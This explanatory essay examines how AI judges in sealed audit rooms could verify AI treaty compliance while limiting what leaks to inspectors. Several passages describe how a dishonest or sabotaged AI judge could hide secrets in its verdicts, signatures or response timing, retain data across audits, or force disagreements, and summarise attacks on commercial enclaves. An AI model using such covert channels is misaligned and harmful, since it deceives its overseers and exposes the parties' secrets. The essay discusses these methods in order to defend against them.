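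If the judge can choose among M answers, each answer reveals at most log₂ M bits on average. Four possible answers allow two bits, and a score from one to ten allows about 3.3. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies the same idea to attacks on language models, where the number of questions an attacker needs is the information sought divided by the information in each answer. Answers that include the model's reasoning or numerical confidence can reveal far more than a "yes" or "no" alone.

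### Finding a number by asking about thresholds

Suppose the inspector knows only that the host's largest training run took between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. A verdict on whether the run exceeded a treaty limit of 10²⁴ narrows that range to either 10²² to 10²⁴ or 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Asking a reliable judge the same question about the same run next month reveals nothing more.

An inspector who may choose the threshold can learn much more. The first question might be whether the figure exceeds about 3.2 × 10²³, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the answer is "yes", the next threshold is about 1.8 × 10²⁴, and each answer halves the remaining range on that scale. A thousandfold range contains about 694 steps of 1 per cent, and ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten questions locate the figure to within 1 per cent.

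Each of these questions looks proper on its own, because the treaty is about whether training runs exceed a set amount of computing. But a rival can combine the answers to learn how much computing went into the host's best model. A rival that also knows how well the model performs can work out how efficient the host's training methods are. A host that approves questions one at a time could easily miss this.

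### Testing the 80-bit limit

The 80-bit limit in *Agentic Witnessing* comes from 40 questions with two-bit answers. It holds no matter how the inspector chooses the questions, because 40 such answers can form only 2⁸⁰ different sequences.

This is far too little to copy a model. Copying the Meta model mentioned earlier would take about 81 billion sessions, or more than eight million years at the pace of Rowstron's audits.

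Rowstron also argues that the limit prevents a 256-bit encryption key from leaking. That is true of one session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits. Three might be enough, because they could reveal 240 bits of the key and leave only 65,536 possibilities, which an ordinary computer could try almost instantly. If the judge could answer only "true" or "false", revealing those 240 bits would take six sessions.

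Keys are also among the easier secrets to protect, since a host can leave them out of the files or replace them after each inspection, but it can't replace a training method that a rival has learned. With the threshold search, an inspector could use 80 bits to pin down eight numerical settings of a training run, each to within 1 per cent across a thousandfold range. Or it could use the session to ask 40 separate questions, such as whether the laboratory has abandoned a certain approach or whether its last large run failed. A budget in bits limits how much information gets out regardless of its value, so an answer that might save a competitor months of work uses no more of the budget than the answer to whether the code has a folder for tests.

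Forty questions may also be too few for an honest audit. Seven of Rowstron's 21 audits with the right paper used more than 40, and the longest used 54. Allowing 54 questions would raise the limit on leaked information to 108 bits.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests a leakage budget on an AI assistant that answers questions about private documents with help from a cloud model and keeps a ledger of what its answers may reveal. The researchers planted a secret code and asked 48 questions meant to extract it. Without a budget, the assistant revealed the code 46 times. With a cap of about 23 bits per answer, it never revealed the code and kept much of the benefit of combining the two models. The paper still describes the cap as too loose to protect a short secret. That seems right, because 23 bits can single out one of nearly nine million possibilities, more than enough for a six-digit code.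 The paper recommends setting the budget according to how much risk of a successful guess the user will accept.

### Leaks outside the answer

The time the judge takes to answer can also leak information. When Rowstron's system audited its own code, six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds each, and the judge generally took longer when it made more file requests. An inspector who timed the answers could therefore estimate how much the judge had to read. A dishonest judge could also send information by deliberately delaying its answers. If the inspector can tell in which minute of an hour an answer arrives, the timing can carry up to 5.9 bits, nearly three times as much as the answer itself.

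Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. The average audit would then last nearly 13 hours, which is a small burden for a state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests releasing results in batches or at random times instead.

Even the inspector's copy of the encrypted log may leak a little, because encryption normally hides a message's content but not its length. The inspector could use the log's length to estimate how much the judge had read, unless the system padded every log to the same size.

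Refusals also reveal information. If the host may refuse to sign a verdict, each question has five possible outcomes, and the maximum for 40 questions rises from 80 bits to 93. Which verdicts the host refuses to sign may matter more than this small increase. If it signs 39 and refuses one about a particular training method, the inspector learns to look more closely at that method. Detailed error messages also leak information, because "file too large" reveals more than "error".

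Deliberate faults are harder to deal with. In Cankaya's design, computers supplied by different parties must agree on a verdict before anything is released. A computer secretly working for the inspector could give a wrong result on purpose, so that the computers disagree and no verdict appears. The inspector learns one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a tolerated fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

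Tolerating even a low rate of faults could leak a lot of information. If the parties tolerate ten faults in 1,000 inspections, a computer rigged to leak secrets can encode about 78 bits in which ten inspections fail, almost as much as a full session in Agentic Witnessing. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable, but warns that even fewer than ten bits can matter when equipment the inspector controls handles the host's weights and data.

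### Secrets hidden in the verdicts

A dishonest judge could also choose its verdicts to encode a secret instead of reporting what it found. The leakage limit still applies, because the judge can't send more bits than its permitted answers can carry. Later sections discuss whether the parties could rule out such hidden behaviour.

An earlier arms control plan had a similar weakness. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile". A Soviet-built module would add a checksum to show that the answer was genuine.

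Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, realised that digital signatures could carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one missile silo in 1,000. The first hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature methods could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost, and ScienceBlogs reports doubts about parts of the story, including which missile it concerned. But *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes the same problem, in which sensors should report the number of missiles but not their location. It adds that Simmons presented the problem to academics as a puzzle about two prisoners planning an escape because the real application was classified.

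The signature on an AI judge's verdict could likewise hold more secret information than the verdict itself, and the 80-bit limit counts only the verdicts. A good defence is to leave as few free choices as possible. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a system in which a small program rejects any message that departs from a standard form, so AI agents can't signal through the order of fields or alternative names for the same tool. Proving that each message followed the rules took about 27.5 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter in an inspection.

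Even when the form of a verdict is fixed, the sender may be able to choose between answers. Tailor shows that if the rules leave M acceptable answers and the sender can choose freely among them, the choice can carry log₂ M bits. Open-ended treaty questions therefore risk leaking the host's secrets, as well as giving the inspector unreliable answers. A judge that gives a false answer about whether a file exists may be caught later, but it could answer a borderline question about a project's purpose either way without looking wrong.

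### Restricting the questions

Fixing the questions before the inspection prevents a threshold search and lets the host work out beforehand what it may reveal. If 40 fixed questions each have a 99 per cent chance of the expected answer, and the answers are unrelated, an honest judge reveals about 3.2 bits in total. However, the inspector can't follow up on a suspicious answer, and the host gets more time to prepare.

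The parties could keep most of the benefit of follow-up questions by moving the agent that asks them into the sealed environment. In Rowstron's tests, the agent was outside and saw every small answer. If only its five one-word conclusions left the environment, and each had four possible values, they could leak at most ten bits. The inspector would no longer see the small answers, so it would have even less to check the conclusions against.

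Rowstron also suggests letting the host approve each question before the judge answers it. This would stop an obvious attempt to read out a key, but would also show the host every secret test and let it block the question that matters most. To make refusals less revealing, the host could approve or reject questions before knowing which records they will apply to. A neutral panel could then rule on any rejection.

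Whatever questions the inspectors ask, the limit on leaked information has to cover the whole life of the treaty. If each inspection can leak 80 bits, four inspections a year at each of 20 sites could reveal up to 6,400 bits a year, enough for 25 encryption keys. Tailor's analysis confirms that the limits for separate messages add up even if each message depends on the ones before it.

How the parties count leaked bits affects how long a budget lasts. Suppose a site has a lifetime budget of 200 bits and answers 40 fixed yes-or-no questions every quarter. If the parties count the average of 3.2 bits an inspection, the budget lasts more than 15 years. If they assume that a dishonest judge uses every answer to send a full bit, it runs out after five inspections. A rival state would probably insist on the worst-case count. The inspector would then need to save some of the budget for a real suspicion,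 and the host could gain by waiting until the budget had run out.

A single verdict covering several sites leaks less than a separate verdict on each. If each of 20 sites is 99 per cent likely to be compliant, separate verdicts reveal about 1.6 bits on average and at most 20, while one verdict on whether all 20 comply reveals about 0.7 bits on average and at most one. But wrongly flagging even one site can make the combined verdict wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites, there is a 33 per cent chance that it flags at least one when all 20 comply. The combined verdict also doesn't show which site failed, and finding a single offender could take five more questions.

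### Adding noise

A system can also hide secrets by making some of its answers wrong at random. Differential privacy precisely measures how much this hides. It requires the system's outputs to be almost equally likely whether or not a particular item is in the data. Adding or removing the item may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the requirement is. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) uses a version that would suit inspections, which compares the system's outputs with those of a simulator that never sees the protected details.

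For a yes-or-no verdict, the simplest method is to report the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Wrong verdicts | Most that one verdict can reveal on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.87 bits |
| 8 | 0.03% | Almost 1 bit |

This is a poor trade-off for a treaty. At ε = 4, the noise reduces the maximum leakage by only 13 per cent. But if one host in a hundred is a violator, nearly two-thirds of the "not compliant" verdicts would be false alarms caused by the noise, even with a perfect judge. The inspector could repeat the check and take the majority verdict, but each repeat would use up more of the privacy budget.

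Noise may reduce an AI judge's accuracy by more than some experiments suggest. *ContextLeak* (2025) reports that language models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed at any ε from 1 upwards. The noise protected private examples in the models' instructions, but the models gained little from seeing those examples. The paper cautions that the models had probably seen similar test material in training, so the result may not reflect the real trade-off between privacy and accuracy. An AI judge can't answer from general knowledge, because the right verdict depends on the host's private records.

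For arithmetic rules, adding noise to the measurement makes more sense than adding it to the verdict. The system could adjust the measured total of the host's operations by a random amount of up to 10 per cent, keep that amount fixed for the whole period, and compare the result with the limit. A run at half the limit would always pass, and a threshold search would find the true figure only to within about 10 per cent. The verdict could be wrong only near the limit, so a careful host would need to stay about 10 per cent below it. That seems a reasonable requirement, but the method doesn't help with questions about what code is for.

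### What to release after a "no"

The details a government needs before it can act on a "no" may be the very secrets that the sealed environment protects. Releasing them in stages lets the parties stop as soon as they have settled the matter. For a treaty with nine rules, 20 sites, monthly records and a million files, the stages might look like this:

| What the system releases | Approximate bits | What the inspector can do |
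|---|---|---|
| Which rule the host broke | 3 | Ask for an explanation |
| Which site and month | 8 | Check satellite images and power records |
| The fingerprint of a suspect file | 20 | Ask the host to account for that file |
| A 30-word explanation | 200 | Judge how serious the violation is |
| The file itself | Thousands to trillions | Check the finding |

The fingerprint stage comes from Cankaya, who suggests that the system could release only the hashes of the suspect data after a violation. The inspector already has the hashes, so it learns which record is suspect but not what the record contains. The host can look up the record and may have an innocent explanation. Cankaya would also let hosts publish rough labels for their hashes, so the inspector might learn that the suspect item was a reply to a user rather than a downloaded file.

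A longer explanation can leak much more than a fingerprint, because a single sentence can describe the idea behind a new training method. Opening Rowstron's encrypted log would explain the verdict but also expose the files quoted in the log. Encrypting each question's summary separately would let a host open one and keep the rest closed.

Staged disclosure also gives the inspecting state a reason to cause false alarms. If every "not compliant" verdict opens another layer of the host's records, a state that can trigger a false one gains access to secrets it couldn't ask for directly. The parties could discourage this by making the inspecting state give up a later inspection whenever an investigation clears the host. But that would also discourage honest states from following up weak evidence, which is sometimes the only evidence of a violation.

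A host that refuses to go further is not necessarily guilty, since the suspect file may contain its most valuable lawful research. For ongoing violations, such as running an unapproved model, the system could give the details only to the host and allow it 60 days to stop. The judge would then look again and release "resolved" or "not resolved". This second verdict would leak at most one more bit, although a cheating host would learn what the judge can detect. The procedure would not work for a forbidden training run that had already finished, because the host could delete the copy of the model that the judge had found and keep another elsewhere.

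## MIRI's design for a sealed audit room, and erasing it afterwards

Limiting what verdicts may reveal is useful only if nothing else gets out of the sealed environment. Naci Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes how two hostile states might build one. It assumes that the host and the inspector are governments with the world's best hackers, each working with all of its domestic companies. It also assumes that the host wants to break the rules unnoticed and that the inspector wants to steal the host's weights, code and data.

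The paper also assumes that neither government will trust a chip from the other, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the trace elements in its silicon. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. With this and the nuclear experience in mind, Cankaya recommends against a shared processor. Instead, each side would bring a computer it trusts, and both sides would have to trust only simple parts such as glass fibres, one-way links and enclosures.

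### One audit, from request to verdict

The room is inside the host's data centre and might hold as few as three racks of equipment. It contains at least three computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Their only connections to the outside are a few controlled links.

The inspector collects fingerprints of the host's network traffic from devices on the host's cables, and starts an audit by picking some of them. It sends its choice into the room through a link that carries light in only one direction, because only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light sensor. The host can also put a splitter on the line to watch for light coming back. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that a signal entering one comes out of both. It has no logic to sabotage,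 and either side can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The host then supplies the records that match the fingerprints, a description of each record, and whatever the computers need to repeat the work. Splitters deliver the same data to all three computers, so the host can't show them different files. Each computer checks the fingerprints, pieces the fragments of traffic back together and compares them with the host's description. It then repeats the recorded work, for instance by running the declared model on a user's request to see whether it gives the recorded reply. Finally, screening software, which may include an AI judge, decides whether the work broke a rule.

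The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If the verdict is all-clear, the default output is only the fingerprints the inspector asked about. A host that can't produce a matching record fails the audit outright. If the repeated work gives a different result, the parties have to investigate whether the host lied or the equipment is faulty. They also investigate if the computers disagree.

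The light that carries a verdict could also carry hidden information, for example if the inspector's laser slightly varied its colour. The verdict therefore passes through equipment that the host controls, which converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the same bits with a new laser. This conversion removes variations in the light, and a random delay removes any message in the timing. But the host could now change "not compliant" to "compliant", so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's computer, which compares it with what it sent.

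If that computer finds a difference, it must warn the inspector outside, and any alarm could also leak secrets. Cankaya lists secure alarms as an open question for the devices on the host's cables, and the same problem applies here. The inspector's computer could instead sign its verdict, so that the inspector would notice any change. Each message would need to have only one valid signature, to close the hidden channel that Simmons discovered.

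### A simple computer in charge of a fast one

The computer that each party trusts is a pair of machines. Running a modern AI model takes fast chips and a huge amount of software, which nobody can check completely. Engineers can mathematically prove that a very simple device works correctly, but such a device is far too slow to run the model. In Cankaya's design, the simple device supervises the fast one. It assigns the work, checks the results and controls what data the fast machine receives.

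Suppose the records show that a model gave a certain reply to a user. The supervisor gives the fast machine the model and the user's request, but not the recorded reply. Even if someone has sabotaged the fast machine to protect the host, it has no recorded reply to copy, so it can pass only by doing the computation. The supervisor then compares the two replies, which takes very little logic. TrustGuard, an earlier research system, used a similar guard to check a processor's work before releasing it. The guard's hardware design took only 3,543 lines of code, which Cankaya considers short enough for a formal proof.

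Withholding the answer gives less protection when the fast machine runs an AI judge. The first time the judge reads a file, the supervisor has no recorded verdict to compare with, so a sabotaged machine that always returned "compliant" would pass. The protection has to come from the other parties' machines, which an attacker would need to sabotage in the same way.

### What agreement between the computers proves

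If all three computers run the same judge on the same files, they should produce exactly the same output. Matching outputs then show that the agreed judge ran. Remote attestation serves roughly the same purpose, but it requires everyone to trust a chipmaker. Like an attestation, matching outputs don't show that the judge was right, because a file that misleads the judge on one computer will mislead it on all three.

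Three different judges would be harder to fool all at once, but they would disagree more often. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant records, and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree in about 14 per cent of audits of compliant records. Every disagreement leads to an investigation, which is likely to expose more of the host's secrets. Running one judge on all three computers therefore seems the better starting point, provided the two states can agree on a judge and have another way to catch its mistakes.

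Even the same judge can give different results on different chips. Computers round numbers as they go, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary between chips. A tiny difference occasionally changes one word of a model's output, and the text after it then changes too. Cankaya argues that one computer can reproduce another's output exactly, given the weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they were processing at once. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with software that imitates the original chip's rounding. That software is not yet efficient, and a capable AI judge could easily be a hundred times larger than Qwen3 4B.

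Requiring agreement also gives the host a veto. A guilty host could set its own computer to answer "compliant" to everything, and no adverse verdict would leave the room. The inspector would still see that the computers had disagreed, and a host whose audits kept ending that way would look guilty. But the inspector's computer could cause disagreements too. Reporting which computer disagreed with the other two would help and takes at most two bits, though its value depends on the third party's independence.

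### Attacks on commercial enclaves

The parties need most of this equipment because, in an inspection between states, they can't rely on commercial enclaves to keep data from a machine's owner. Academics showed this in 2025 when they published three attacks, each of which involved fitting a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory.

The first two attacks affected an older generation of memory. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. Battering RAM broke Intel's and AMD's protections with a circuit board that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace. KU Leuven suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance agency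 could get that access.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe the third attack, on current servers, in *TEE.fail*. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false statements about what any computer was running. They also passed off an attestation from someone else's Nvidia chip as their own, and ran AI software unprotected while appearing to run it in an enclave. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, but Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

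The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's protections still do not cover such attacks (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). After Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an extra encryption feature on some processors and urged customers to guard their machines, SecurityWeek reports. AMD does list fixes from December 2025 for at least one other physical attack that was also outside its promises (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). But Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, according to Chuang and colleagues.

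The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts it to keep them physically secure. In an inspection, the host owns the building and controls the operating system, so it has everything these attacks require. It could forge an attestation and run a fake judge. Moving the enclave to the inspector's territory would put the host's secrets at risk instead.

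Guarding the server may not be enough either. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers that needs no physical access. It lets a dishonest cloud operator read and change protected memory and forge attestations, and it worked every time. An enclave could still be a useful extra obstacle in Cankaya's room, but the verdict shouldn't depend on it.

### Why the judge has to forget

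Anyone who removed the judge's computer after an audit could be removing secrets with it. The computer holds files, notes and the intermediate numbers that a language model stores for text it has read, from which an expert could reconstruct much of the text. Reading files doesn't change a model's weights, but a sabotaged machine could hide data in them by altering the least important bit of each one. In a model with 405 billion weights, those bits would hold about 50 gigabytes.

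Keeping the computer in the room indefinitely doesn't fully prevent leaks. A dishonest judge that remembers January's files could leak one or two bits of information about them through July's verdict and keep track of what it had already sent. If the parties erase everything between audits, it is harder for the judge to leak a long secret piece by piece.

The simplest way to erase a computer is to give it a reset command, but this relies on the computer under suspicion to erase itself and report whether it succeeded. Cutting the power clears ordinary memory, usually within seconds or minutes, though it takes longer if the chips are very cold. It doesn't clear disks or the small permanent memories that hold startup software. Destroying the hardware is more convincing, and cheap enough for disks, but a rack of recent AI chips costs millions of dollars. Destruction would also prevent the inspector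 from checking whether the host had tampered with its computer.

### Proof of erasure

The alternative is to overwrite the memory with random numbers and check that they are all there. Suppose a computer has 100 gigabytes of memory. The checker sends it 100 gigabytes of random numbers, then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a computer that kept 10 gigabytes of old data would be missing a tenth of the new numbers. It would answer 50 questions correctly only about once in 200 attempts. The checker would need to ask about 460 questions to have a 99 per cent chance of catching a computer that kept just one gigabyte.

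The test fails if another machine can store the numbers and supply the answers. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) notes that earlier methods usually assumed there was no outside help, or jammed nearby radio signals to prevent it. He proves that, under standard assumptions, no method works if the helper can be right beside the checker, but that one exists if helpers must stay beyond some minimum distance. Signals from distant helpers take longer to arrive, so the checker sets a time limit for each answer.

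Cankaya describes the test as a way for the inspector to check the host's servers. In the audit room, the host instead needs to check that the inspector's computer no longer holds the data it read. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a pod, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips, would take tens of minutes, and wiping disks would take hours.

An engineering company called Amodo Design has carried out early tests, which samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes. Sending enough random numbers to fill a rack with 500 terabytes of storage would take two to three hours, even over a fast link. Amodo instead has the computer generate the numbers itself from a short starting value. This creates a new way to cheat, because the computer could delete some of the numbers and calculate them again when asked. To prevent this, each number depends on several earlier ones:

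L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the number for step n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier steps that step n depends on, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. To recover a deleted number, the computer has to redo a long series of earlier steps. The test is secure if that takes longer than the time limit. Amodo's processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or about 40,900 within a limit of one millisecond, so the company required at least 65,536 steps.

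Most of the numbers in such a calculation are too easy to recompute, so the computer has to discard them. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) in one piece would have required calculating about 2,000 numbers for every one kept, which would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made the process much faster. Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. From later tests with Nvidia H200 chips, it estimates that overwriting one tray of a newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

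Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive started at its advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160, and took over an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes could need more than a day. All these times are provisional, because Amodo has already corrected an earlier version that left out part of a security requirement.

### What a wipe can miss

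The one-millisecond limit stops a computer from recalculating deleted numbers, but not from fetching them from another computer. Cankaya estimates that a computer takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory, and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast link. Both fit easily within a millisecond. A much stricter limit could in principle distinguish local reads from remote fetches, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between servers in a data centre. samdorey therefore wants every device wiped at the same time, and notes that network switches have memory too. Preventing remote fetches is easier in the audit room, where the parties can unplug the computers from each other before the test.

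Solid-state drives may also keep old data in spare cells after every available address has been filled, because they contain more flash memory than they report and a controller inside the drive decides which cells to use. Cankaya lists this as an open question. In a room with only three racks, the parties could avoid the problem by using computers without disks or by shredding the disks after each audit.

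Amodo also expects to leave up to one gibibyte unwiped, since the computer needs some software to run the test. This hardly matters if the aim is to stop a host from keeping a secret model, because the weights of the 405-billion-weight model take up about 800 times as much space. But in the audit room, a gibibyte could hold all of a laboratory's training code, so the host would also want to cut the power after the test and replace any chip that keeps its contents without power.

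### The cost of a room at every site

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept this kind of monitoring only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says the devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world should cost under 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre. The audit room costs more. A site with 200,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, has about 2,800 racks, so the audit room's three racks would add about 0.1 per cent. At a site with 30 racks, they would add 10 per cent, not including the cost of guards.

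The room can be this small because it checks only random samples. If 300 samples all pass, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the work broke the rules, however large the site is. This assumes that the check never misses a violation. If it catches only half, the inspector would need about 600 samples for the same confidence. At a site with 200,000 chips, 1 per cent is 2,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's proposed training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. If 10,000 samples all passed a check that misses nothing, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that the share was below 0.03 per cent, or about 60 chips.

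A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argued that the greater difficulty would be making the host's work exactly repeatable, because every program involved would have to behave identically each time and any update could break this. That would burden honest and dishonest work alike, and push both onto computers outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives the same results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek's code was designed to do so. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them. Cankaya suggests checking how models are run first, and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. That order makes sense for engineering, but it postpones the checks on training, which matter most to a treaty that limits training.

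Each room is also another place where secrets could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to protect, but hosts would have to send their secrets out of their own buildings. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement the responsible authorities would accept.

### How much leakage the room can tolerate

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways that computers could leak information without using a network, such as through radio waves or power cables. Cankaya concludes that holding such leaks below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. That limit may be low enough for the host's own servers, since leaking the 405-billion-weight model at one kilobit a second would take about 200 years. But at that rate, a computer in the audit room could take less than a tenth of a second to leak 80 bits, the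 most that *Agentic Witnessing* allows for a whole session.

Cankaya accepts that almost no leaks to the inspector can be tolerated, but replies that guards can protect three racks far more strictly than a whole data centre. Governments already have shielded rooms for secrets, which supports this claim for a few sites. But workers assemble and test the best power filters mostly by hand, so equipping hundreds of rooms could take a long time.

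The design also relies on deterrence. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to get past every layer of defence each time, while the other side needs to catch it only once. Cankaya acknowledges that both sides can rehearse their attacks on copies of the equipment. Deterrence also works only if people treat an alarm as a sign of cheating. The same commenter pointed out that AI judges will raise false alarms, so a host could keep its violations rare enough to pass for errors and wait for the inspector to start ignoring the alarms. Cankaya would test the system beforehand to learn what its usual errors look like, but has not worked out how to investigate alarms that don't match them. That procedure would have to work even when the judge is wrong fairly often.

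Some of the remaining questions are about basic construction. Cankaya doesn't yet know how each side could install its computer without giving the other a chance to tamper with it, or which device should send in the data before the first splitter. No one has settled how to power the room either, since a computer can send signals down a power cable by varying how much power it uses.

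## Huawei's code inspections and proof that records are real and complete

An AI inspector in a perfectly sealed room can still judge only the files that the host puts there. British inspectors ran into this problem with Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment runs in Britain's phone and broadband networks. For years they read Huawei's secret source code but could not show that the networks were running it.

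The inspectors worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. Clearance typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. An Oversight Board published a report each year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

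When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, both sides had to approve it. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, British security teams judged the building secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all the company's source code. So two parties with little trust in each other can agree on a place to inspect secrets, at least when one wants to sell equipment to the other's phone companies.

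The inspectors reported more than a verdict. In 2018 they told the network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and errors that an outsider could use to crash equipment. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. But according to the board's 2020 report, Huawei had to wait in 2019 for the full details of one serious flaw while the British side dealt with it. An AI laboratory would have good reason to fear an inspector that learned of its weaknesses first.

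### Source code that did not match the networks

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the program that a machine runs. The inspectors read Huawei's source code, so they needed a way to check that it matched the compiled programs running in the networks. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. The inspectors could then compile Huawei's source themselves and compare the result with the program in the network. The centre aimed for a slightly weaker standard, "binary equivalence", which allows differences that Huawei can easily explain.

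The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the inspectors had only part of the source code. Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it again the following year. The board's 2018 report notes that every new package contained more code than before.

Having all the source code did not solve the problem. Huawei examined four products and found that none compiled repeatably. The virtual machines it used for compiling contained remnants of earlier builds, some compilers gave inconsistent results, and components with the same version number contained different code. After a lot of work, engineers produced a repeatable build of one product, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have.

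The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, concludes that much of the centre's testing may have been irrelevant to the equipment in use. That seems too harsh, because some of the flaws were serious enough for operators to take emergency action in their live networks. But when inspectors found no flaw in the source code, they could conclude little about the program, which might have been built from different code. Similarly, an AI judge could report a violation it found in partial records, but it could justify a "compliant" verdict only if the records were complete.

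By 2020 the centre had matched eight product builds. According to the board's 2021 report, Huawei also met expectations for eight builds during 2020 and promised equivalence for all network products sold in Britain from that December. The NCSC had doubted that this would last, because each match required a special project outside Huawei's normal process. *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, argues that singling out Huawei was unfair because few makers of operating systems or device software had achieved reproducible builds either.

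The British inspectors had a big advantage because the operators owned the equipment and had no reason to hide which program was in it. In an AI inspection, the host owns both the records and the machines.

An AI model's training data and training software are roughly equivalent to source code, and the host builds the weights from them. A judge could read a training log perfectly and still give a worthless verdict if the logged training didn't produce the weights in use.

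### Are these the weights in use?

If the host has submitted a fingerprint of each model, the judge can confirm that the file it is examining matches. But the host could submit one model's fingerprint and run a different model, so the inspector also needs evidence from the machines.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to collect fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The inspector fits a tap to the cables that connect the group, which can be as small as a few hundred chips, to the outside. The tap copies everything that passes, computes a fingerprint of each small bundle of data, and sends out only the fingerprints. It has fixed circuits and no software, and can't distinguish a user's question from a model's reply or part of a file. The host keeps the data and recomputes the fingerprints to check that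 the tap sent nothing else. The tap doesn't send the time, because the last digits could be used to hide information, so both sides note when each fingerprint arrives.

If the host computes the fingerprints itself, it can fingerprint a false record. A tap on the cable fingerprints the data that passed through it, before the host knows which bundles the inspector will ask about. If the host used an undeclared model, rerunning the declared model in the audit room should give a different reply.

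Ordinary network taps are common. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to tap and record its network in Frankfurt. The version for treaties still needs engineering tests and trial attacks. It also works only if the chips have no other way to communicate, so the design includes guards and shielding.

Exact reruns are difficult because of the rounding differences between chips mentioned earlier. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order can change even on the same chip, because it also depends on how many requests the chip is processing together (the batch size). In one experiment, a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times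 on a setting that should have removed all randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

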